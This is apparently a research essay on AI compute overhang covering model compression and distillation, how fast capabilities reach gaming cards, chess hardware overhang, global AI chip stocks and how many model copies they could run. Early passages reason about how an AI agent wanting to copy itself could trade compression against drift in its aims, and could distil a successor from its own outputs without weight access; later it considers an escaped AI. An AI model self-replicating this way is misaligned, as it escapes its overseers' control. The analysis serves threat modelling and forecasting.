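A compressed model may also differ from the original in what it tries to do. Xin and colleagues measured how far two 4-bit versions of the same model had drifted from it. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i)),

where p is the original's probability for each next token and q the compressed version's. It is zero if the two always agree. They had trained one version further on ordinary text, and it predicted new text exactly as well as the original, with a loss of 0.408. Its divergence was 0.311, however, which means that it gave the original's choices, on average, probabilities about 1.4 times lower. The other version had learned to match the original's probabilities, and its divergence was only 0.004, although its loss was slightly higher at 0.416. A copy can therefore score as well as the original and still behave differently.

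Neither number measures a model's aims, and two models can agree on almost all ordinary text but still act differently in rare situations that matter, such as a chance to deceive somebody. The risk of a difference is clearly greatest when developers distill from text alone, because the student starts from another developer's model, with whatever tendencies it already has, and learns only what appears in the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek gave R1 a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the students trained to imitate R1's answers did not go through that round themselves.

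An AI agent that wanted to copy itself would have to weigh the hardware each copy needs against the risk that the copy has different aims. Exact copies keep its aims but need the most hardware. Copies with 8-bit or carefully made 4-bit weights are probably close to the original and need much less. A distilled student a twentieth of the size could run on far more machines, but it might pursue something else or refuse to cooperate, and the agent would find its aims as hard to check as human developers find those of a new model. An agent that cares about its own goals might therefore be willing to make far fewer copies than compression allows.

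Distillation may be the only one of these methods available to an agent that can't access its own weights. Quantization and pruning require the weights, but a student model can be trained on text the agent writes. The agent would also need an open-weight model to start from and a server for a few days, and its successor would resemble it only as far as the student could learn from that text.

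## How quickly a capability reaches cheap hardware

Somebody with a gaming computer can run a compressed version of a large model or wait for a different, smaller model with the same abilities. Small models keep improving because developers distill larger ones into them and find better ways to train them. Newer graphics cards can also hold larger models. Researchers measure the combined effect as the lag between when a capability first appears in any model and when it appears in one that runs on cheap hardware.

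### From the frontier to a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured this lag for the best gaming card then on sale, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch first calculated the largest model that fits on the card along with its key-value cache.

The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 gibibytes (2^30 bytes each). One instance with 8,000 tokens of context uses about 6.6 gibibytes for its cache, and other software uses about 2. The remaining memory can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The previous card, the RTX 4090, could hold about 27 billion.

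The researchers then collected the scores of the best open models below these limits and of the best models of any size. They fitted a straight line to each series and calculated the average time gap between the lines. The small models were 7.4 months behind on the science test GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, including these two, so the three lags are not independent. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

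The July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the index, slightly above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which was nearly eight months older. But LM Arena's voters still rated it below o1, at 1,382 points to 1,398.

Epoch AI had not repeated the study by late November 2026, judging by its list of publications on the subject, *Open-weight models*, but its newer data allow a rough check. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and would fit on an RTX 5090. It scores 144.9, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released 12 months earlier, but below o3 (147.3), released 10 months earlier.

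That suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, but the score is uncertain, and the true lag could be anywhere from about 6 months to more than a year. An unscored small model, such as Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, may also have been better. If the lag is still about a year, a gaming card at the end of 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as the best of late 2025.

### Open-weight models of any size

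The lag is shorter for people who can use larger machines. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

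The average lag was four months with this lenient test and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study had found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index instead and asked when a closed model had first reached the same score. The table adds two results for particular skills.

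| Comparison | Date | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, lenient test | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, higher score required | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
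| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The best open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score among them in May 2026. An earlier model in the same family, Kimi K2, needs a server with eight H100s even at 4 bits per weight. The chips cost about $208,000, but renting all eight would cost about $22 an hour at October's average price. A new capability therefore seems to reach anyone who can rent a server after four to seven months, and the owner of a gaming card several months later.

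### Smaller models and cheaper tokens

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measures how fast models reaching a given score have shrunk. Puri used the results of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For a given average score and date, Puri took all the models that had exceeded the score by then and found the size that a quarter of them were below. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The year was probably 2024, because the leaderboard closed in February 2025.

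Since 35 percent was well below the leaderboard's best score of 52, the tenfold fall applies to fairly ordinary models. It also depends on which models people uploaded. If they uploaded many small variants of one good model, the size would fall even without further technical progress.

A second estimate goes by the name of the "densing law". In 2024 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's capability density as

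density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a fixed reference family of models would need for the same score. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three to three and a half months, which means an eleven- to sixteenfold increase each year. At that rate, a capability that first appears in a model with a trillion parameters fits into 40 billion after 14 to 16 months. That is slightly longer than the lag for gaming cards, but the starting size is only a guess, since the leading companies rarely disclose the size of their models.

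The price per token at equal performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Puri gives the example of OpenAI, which charged $120 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-4 in early 2023 and about a fifteenth of that for GPT-4.1, which performs comparably on many benchmarks.

A tenfold fall in price over 23 months is a factor of 3.3 a year. Cheaper chips can explain only a factor of about two over the whole period, even at Epoch AI's higher estimate of 49 percent a year. The remaining factor of about five must come from smaller models, more efficient ways to run them and lower profit margins. Because nobody outside the companies knows how much margins contributed, prices are weaker evidence than model sizes.

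### What the scores leave out

All of these measurements except the LM Arena votes rely on benchmarks, and developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without making it much more useful. Epoch AI considers this more likely for small open models and warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. This fits its own data, in which the lag is longest on LM Arena, where users write the questions. Open-weight models of all sizes also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen.

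Evidence from practical use is mixed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. By August 2026, they considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The objection is therefore weaker for large open-weight models, but it still applies to models that fit on a gaming card, which also have less room for factual knowledge.

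Long reasoning leaves less memory for the model itself. Epoch AI had earlier found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. A model that writes 20,000 tokens per answer needs about 15 gibibytes of cache instead of 6.6. By the same calculation as before, an RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. At 100,000 tokens, this kind of cache wouldn't fit on the card even without the model, although developers can make caches smaller.

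A card also needs 40 times as long to generate a 20,000-token answer as a 500-token one, so two models with the same score can need very different amounts of hardware time per task if one writes longer answers.

For short questions, a lag of about a year is a better guess than six months. The lag is probably longer for an agent that works on one task for hours, but none of these studies measured it.

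### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Falling requirements help everyone, including the companies that already have the most computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of this. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware price-performance, the function f_h, determines how much computing those dollars buy, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well the resulting AI performs:

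performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys better performance each year, so the largest investors also move ahead. They are usually the first to reach a new capability, and they have something better by the time others reach it.

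One can estimate how far behind the others would be. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and budgets stay fixed,

delay in years = log(larger budget / smaller budget) / log(g).

Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data bring about a threefold gain each year. Multiplying this by 1.49 for cheaper chips gives a g of about 4.5. A developer with a hundredth of the largest budget would then reach a capability three years after the leader, and one with a ten-thousandth would reach it six years after.

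The measured lags are much shorter, mainly because most people never train the models they run. Pilz and colleagues note that when a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the investment, and that a thief could also skip it by stealing the weights. How quickly a capability spreads therefore depends partly on whether developers choose to publish their weights. If the companies behind the best open-weight models stopped publishing them, the lag for everyone else could grow from months to years, though distillation, or training on text generated by commercial models, would still help smaller developers.

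Several conditions can weaken the leaders' advantage. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, which lets smaller developers catch up. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing barely improves them. Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed much computing. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training computation, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. However, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than anyone else and keep many of their best methods secret, which widens their lead.

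If the leaders do encounter a dangerous capability first, they have some months to prepare before others get it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models for defense, for instance by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. That time may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models in cybersecurity by six to seven months, so defenders had such skills to themselves for about that long. In areas such as biology, where attack may be easier than defense, even a long lead might not help much.

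Cheap hardware can already support other harmful uses. Puri estimated the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on real cases. Ten secondhand V100 chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars, would be enough for any of them. This estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which Puri considers likely but not fully proven.

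An AI able to escape its developers' control would most likely appear first among the largest models, when gaming cards are still too small to run it. About a year later, a model with similar scores might fit on a gaming card, but it would be a different model, possibly with different aims. By then, the leading companies would have stronger systems to use against it.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

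Language models offer only a few years of data, but chess offers several decades because Elo ratings put players from different periods on a roughly common scale and old programs still run. A forum user called hippke used chess to measure how much better old computers could have played with modern software.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) used Stockfish 8 as its modern chess program, one of the strongest classical programs, which search through millions of positions without a neural network. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then matched each limit to a processor speed and a year. Stockfish reached a rating of 2,850 at the limit matched to a 486 processor from 1994, which was about the rating of the world champion Garry Kasparov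 when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

A year later, hippke (2021) repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish on real old machines. Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, later than first estimated, whereas the chess programs of the time did so only around 2006. The gap was about ten years, not the fifteen that the first version implied.

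The date is still uncertain by a few years. hippke's own benchmarks include a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995, which examines 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move. In the experiment, that many positions gave a rating of nearly 3,000. Whichever date is right, an ordinary mid-1990s computer could have done what IBM needed a supercomputer to do, if anyone had known how to write the program.

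The experiment also shows that a program with plenty of hardware gains little from more, and that even an excellent program plays badly on a slow enough machine. Halving the number of positions searched lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the highest speed, but by 335 at the lowest.

Neural-network chess programs did worse than Stockfish on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish needed only about half as much computing for the same rating, and the difference grew on slower machines. Some old computers might not have had enough memory to run the network. If advanced AI also needs a minimum amount of memory, some of the world's older hardware will be unable to run it, however much the software improves.

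The results from Go are more worrying. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) pointed out that the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while examining just one continuation per move. Older Go programs couldn't reach that level even on large clusters. But KataGo's network had to be trained on modern hardware, so nobody could have produced it on the old machines.

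Christiano asked whether new chess programs are better in general or only better suited to fast computers. Testing this requires running the old program on new hardware as well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good home processors became about eight times as fast. Better software accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the improvement in rating, though hippke tested only fast games.

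A factor of 32 in eight years is about 1.5 a year, far below the tenfold yearly reduction in the size of language models. Chess was a mature field in 2013, and its programs improved through many small, specialized tricks. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that people study chess because its progress is so steady. For some other problems, a single paper has cut the computing required by many orders of magnitude, and for others software has hardly improved for decades. Chess is proof that a ten-year software overhang can exist, but we can't tell from it how large the overhang for general AI is.

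### Whether a new kind of algorithm would need much hardware

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that would work like the brain, expects a far larger overhang. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually find a different algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex. He guesses that one gaming card could run such an AI at human level and speed, and could even train it. Training would take about a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. He expects superintelligence within two years of the new approach first doing anything impressive, after no more than about 30 person-years of further research.

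In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an equally capable AI needs. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, so it is about fast enough if one operation can do the work of one signal.

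A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* accepted the number of signals but objected to comparing it with a graphics card's peak speed. Brain activity is very sparse, and a graphics card handles sparse circuits differently from the brain, so the card's peak speed may overstate what it can do. Storing the brain's connections at one byte per synapse would also take 100 terabytes of memory, which is more than 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. Byrnes's estimate therefore works only if an AI can store the same knowledge and skills far more compactly.

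People who expect gradual progress, such as Paul Christiano, doubt that such an algorithm could go unnoticed until it was nearly finished. They expect weaker but useful versions to appear first, which companies would then invest in and improve step by step. Like Bostrom's critics, they also expect the first human-level AI to need a lot of hardware and more efficient versions to come later, as has happened with language models.

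Byrnes replies that the human cortex proves that a very efficient learning algorithm exists and that decades of work haven't found it. Weaker versions would attract little attention because they would have to compete with language models, which are already good at most things. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that great rewards don't guarantee a quick discovery. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools. The proof also makes it more likely that AI systems will find the new algorithm themselves, if there is one.

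The measured lags support the gradual view for language models, since each capability has appeared first on expensive hardware and reached cheap hardware months later. They don't rule out a different kind of algorithm that would break this pattern, and chess shows that software can leave much of a computer's potential unused for years. Byrnes's numbers are much more speculative than the lags or the chess evidence, because they depend on a theory of the brain that nobody has turned into a working AI.

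If he is right, the largest investors would have no particular advantage. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI from scratch. Ordinary gaming cards could run it from its first day, and defenders would lose the months of warning they get now.

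## How much AI computing power exists and how many copies it could run

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined peak speed of about 20 million H100s. Large companies hold most of these chips in data centers. The number of copies of an AI the chips could run depends as much on their memory as on their speed.

### Counting the chips

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from their revenue. Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 percent of total AI computing power, reported about $111 billion of revenue from AI computing products in the nine months to October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers split such figures among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what the company told investors, then divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.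 For Google's chips, they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges the chips' production. Their estimates for Amazon are the least certain and combine a disclosure by the company with the size of its known data centers and some analysts' estimates.

The largest of these estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of 10 or 15 percent hardly matter for an overhang, but estimates for a single chip model in a single quarter are usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

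To add different chips together, Epoch AI divides each one's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The stock of 20 million H100 equivalents can therefore perform about 4 × 10^22 such operations a second. This measure doesn't include memory, so an H200 counts as one H100 even though it has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80 and can hold far more key-value caches.

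Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold per quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. A sixfold surge in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, raised this average. In October 2026, Epoch AI put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

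The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million, bringing the total to just over 50 million by the end of the year. Buyers need time to install new chips. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. With a delay of one or two quarters, 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026.

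That is somewhat ahead of AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million at the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI calculated from its records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all they use. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A few companies under one government could therefore decide whether to switch most of the world's AI computing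 power to a new system.

### Gaming cards, phones and ordinary servers

Epoch AI counts only chips designed for AI in data centers. The table gives a rough idea of what other computers would add. The numbers of computers in use and their average speeds are assumptions, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Hardware | Assumed number in use | 8-bit operations per second, each | H100-equivalents in total | Memory, each |
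|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 200 million | 100 trillion | 10 million | 10 GB |
| Phones | 5 billion | 5 trillion | 13 million | 6 GB |
| Ordinary servers | 80 million | 5 trillion | 0.2 million | 256 GB |

Together, these devices had slightly more theoretical computing power than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A year later, they would have less than half as much as the AI chips, because the number of AI chips grows much faster.

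Most of this speed is useless for a large model. Kimi K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Holding it would take fifty average gaming cards, which would have to exchange results over home internet connections for every token. One such card can hold a model with perhaps 10 billion parameters. A phone can hold an even smaller one, but the model would have to share memory with the phone's other software, and running it constantly would overheat the phone and drain its battery within hours.

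Under these assumptions, ordinary servers together hold about 20 exabytes of memory (20 billion gigabytes), more than ten times as much as 20 million H100s. They read that memory slowly, though, and do little arithmetic per second. Two or three servers could together hold Kimi K2.6 but would generate only a few tokens a second, like the old server described earlier.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

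The first section compared the total work of training a model with the work of running it. The same two formulas also give a rate. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the length of the training run in seconds. The cluster performs 6ND operations in that time, and each token it writes afterwards takes 2N, so

tokens per second = (6 × N × D / T) / (2 × N) = 3 × D / T

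instances = 3 × D / (T × tokens per second for each instance).

The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size, if the amount of training text and the training time stay the same. A model ten times larger needs a cluster ten times as fast to train it, but each copy also takes ten times as much computing power to run. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, which raises the number of copies.

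Reinforcement learning changes the formula slightly. The model generates its own practice attempts, which takes 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes another 6N. The cluster can therefore generate 4D/T tokens a second, if D is the number of tokens in those attempts. Training also directly tests how many copies the cluster can run, since generating millions of attempts at once already involves running many copies.

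Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* considers a cluster that performs 10^21 FLOP per second. That would take 2.5 million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, about one and a half times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. After training a model for a year, the cluster can use it to write 23 million tokens a second. If each instance writes ten tokens a second, the cluster can run 2.3 million instances, or nearly one per chip.

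The formula gives a slightly higher answer. A year of training comes to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. A common rule, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the developer would train a model with 16 trillion parameters on 320 trillion tokens, and 3D/T would be 31 million tokens a second. A larger model trained on less text would explain the earlier, lower figure. With 22 trillion parameters and 240 trillion tokens, or 11 per parameter, the formula gives 23 million. The 16-trillion-parameter model would also produce 23 million tokens a second if the chips were only three quarters as efficient at generating text as at training.

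The supply of text matters more than this difference. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If Finnveden's developer had no more text than that and spent the year training an enormous model on it, the cluster could then generate only 1.4 million tokens a second.

devrandom's *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) starts from measured speeds instead. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and each H100 can write about 2,000 tokens a second with that model. If an instance needs 40 tokens a second, the cluster can run

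24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1,200,000 instances.

devrandom's figures agree fairly well with the formula. Training the model takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7.6 days on the whole cluster at 40 percent of peak speed, so 3D/T comes to 69 million tokens a second. devrandom's figures give 48 million, which is lower because an H100 writing 2,000 tokens a second runs at only about 28 percent of its peak speed, rather than 40 percent.

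devrandom assumed that the ratio would be about the same for the first AGI, which would mean a million copies on the day training ends. The post supports this by comparing Llama 3 with a child. Over 20 years, a child takes in about 6 × 10^15 bits, mostly through the eyes, while Llama 3's training text contained about 2 × 10^14. If a human-level AI needs as much data as a human does, D will not shrink. The comparison is loose, because most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive and text is far denser. devrandom also named two ways the overhang could turn out smaller. A new method might need a much smaller training cluster, or many weaker models working together might reach AGI first, at a higher hardware cost per AGI.

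### Whether memory runs out first

The main objection to such estimates is that they count only arithmetic operations. A commenter on devrandom's post argued that memory already limits how many instances a cluster can run, and will limit it more as models become more like brains.

An H100 can perform hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. In training, all the tokens of a text pass through the model together, so the chip uses each fetched weight thousands of times. A model writes one token at a time, so hundreds of instances have to write at once to keep the chip busy. They share each fetched weight, but each instance needs its own key-value cache.

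The commenter's most extreme example is a model with 100 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. If each instance's cache took 1 percent as much memory as the weights, a million instances would need roughly 10 million GPUs.

Another commenter replied that writing a token was in practice only three to ten times as expensive as reading one. At the time, OpenAI charged three times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and Anthropic charged five times as much. If memory made writing a hundred times less efficient, the companies would have had to charge far more for output. The first commenter answered that prices are averages over many customers, most of whom sent short requests with small caches. An agent that fills its context would cost much more to run than the average price suggests.

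Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supports both of them. It models Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s, which are Blackwell chips. For B simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the time to finish them all is the larger of

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

The rack needs 869 milliseconds to fetch all the weights 1,000 times, once for each token written, plus half a millisecond per request to fetch that request's cache. Memory is the limit up to about 870 requests, after which arithmetic is. Each request takes 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, one to read 8,000 tokens and half to write 1,000, so an output token takes four times as much arithmetic time as an input token. That ratio is very close to the price ratios in the second commenter's reply.

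Longer contexts sharply reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens a second for requests of this length, but only 500 million if each request has 128,000 tokens to read. Most of this fortyfold drop comes from the extra reading rather than from memory. The rack reads 128 tokens for every one it writes instead of eight, which accounts for a factor of 14. The remaining factor of about three comes from larger caches and from comparing each token with more earlier ones.

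The drop would be smaller for an agent that keeps its cache between steps, because it doesn't reread its whole history for every 1,000 tokens. But the cache then occupies memory the whole time.

### devrandom's estimate with memory included

Repeating devrandom's calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows more clearly how much memory limits the number of instances. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, the number would rise from 1.2 million to 2.6 million, because Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, while the Llama model uses all 70 billion of its parameters.

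A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so roughly 9,500 GB200s, or 132 racks, have the same peak speed as Meta's cluster. Each rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up half a terabyte, which leaves 12.9 terabytes for caches. The model stores a compressed list of numbers for each token instead of full keys and values, so a cache of 8,000 tokens takes up 0.28 gigabytes and one of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 gigabytes. One rack can hold about 2,900 of the longer caches.

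For each token, the rack also has to read all the memory it is using. Its memory is rated to deliver 576 terabytes a second. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems achieve about 30 percent of the rated speed, which would be 173 terabytes a second. When its memory is full, the rack can therefore read all of it about 13 times a second, so each instance can write about 13 tokens a second. For each instance to write 40 tokens a second, the rack can read at most 4.3 terabytes per token. Subtracting the weights leaves 3.8 terabytes, enough for about 850 long caches.

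The table gives the results for all 132 racks at 40 tokens a second. The middle column scales down Epoch AI's totals, in which every request starts without a cache. The last column is for instances that keep their caches. Its figures leave out short delays between tokens, which would lower them, and some software tricks that would raise them.

| Context per instance | Instances that read their text again for every 1,000 tokens | Instances that keep their caches |
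|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.4 million | 1.8 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 420,000 | 580,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 35,000 | 110,000 |

Accounting for memory and the work of reading lowers the arithmetic-only estimate of 2.6 million copies by less than half for short tasks, but by a factor of 24 to 75 for agents with long histories. The estimate for long histories matters more for an overhang, because an AI that does research or runs a company needs to remember what it has been doing.

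But the objection has weakened since 2024. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section needs 0.33 megabytes of cache per token. Kimi K2.6 has ten times as many parameters but needs only about a tenth as much cache per token. Developers have shrunk the caches because long contexts are expensive, and they still have a strong incentive to shrink them further.

### What the whole stock could run

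Epoch AI's totals cover 3.4 million chips with about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and assume that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. The last column of the table extends these totals to the whole world by assuming that the other 60 percent would perform equally well.

| Context per instance | Tokens written per second | Instances at 35 tokens a second | Scaled up to all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
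|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 1.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 430 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 36 million |

Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and the leading models are larger. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as the Chinese company Moonshot AI does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the hardware that could run 36 million long-context instances of Kimi K2.6 could run about 10 million of GPT-5.5.

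The stock has grown since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that its capacity for running agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. If the same growth applies to all of 2026, the estimate of 10 million rises to roughly 25 to 45 million by the end of the year. Some of the chips in the stock will still be waiting for installation then.

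These figures assume that everyone stops using the chips for anything else. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second, counting both input and output. With short requests, the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's calculation could process 180 billion tokens a second. So if a model like Kimi K2.6 had handled all of those providers' requests, it would have used about 3 percent of those chips' capacity.

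The other 97 percent was not necessarily idle. Many requests go to larger models or have much longer contexts, and providers need spare capacity for busy hours. Developers also use a lot of hardware for work other than serving customers. OpenAI split its computing about equally between serving customers and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Still, to run millions of copies of a new system, a company would mostly have to interrupt research and training, which is easier than cutting off paying customers.

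### Whether a million copies would achieve much

devrandom expects a million copies of an AGI to amount to a superintelligence, because they could divide up a problem as a human organization does and cooperate better than humans can. Several commenters doubted this. One asked whether 100,000 instances of GPT-4 working together were as smart as a hypothetical GPT-7 would be, and thought the evidence so far said no. Organizations get more done than individuals, in this commenter's view, but they are not much smarter than their members, because it is hard to combine many people's thinking.

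Part of the answer depends on the serial bottlenecks that Sandberg described. If a fraction s of a project is sequential and n copies share the rest equally, the project goes faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if 5 percent of a project must be done in sequence, 100 copies finish it 17 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it only 20 times as fast. A million copies are much more useful if they work on thousands of separate projects, or if they search for something that any one of them might find, such as a security hole or a new drug.

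Faster copies help with sequential work, but hardware can increase the number of copies far more than their speed. On a GB200 rack running only a few instances, fetching Kimi K2.6's weights takes about 3 milliseconds per token, and Epoch AI found a fixed delay of about 5 more. Each instance then writes about 125 tokens a second, three times devrandom's figure of 40. A small draft model can guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check in one pass, which might triple the speed again. devrandom mentions a specialized chip from Groq that runs a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second. So running a few copies per rack instead of thousands makes each one perhaps ten times as fast. That would help a researcher a great deal, but it wouldn't speed up physical experiments.

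Unlike people, copies can share what they learn, which is a clear advantage. Developers can train one copy further and load its new weights into all the others, whereas each person has to learn a skill separately. A commenter objected that such updates don't combine well, because training a model on one task tends to make it worse at unrelated ones, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Merging a million separately trained copies into one model of the same size would therefore lose much of what they had learned.

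Another commenter answered that large training runs already combine updates from thousands of chips, some of them slightly out of date. This commenter imagined millions of copies doing ordinary work, each occasionally sending back a few kilobytes of text about something new or difficult. A few thousand central GPUs would train on these reports and send out new weights, so that no copy would be more than a few hours out of date. devrandom added that most experience doesn't need to go into the weights. For example, a copy that has searched part of a problem and found nothing can report that in a sentence.

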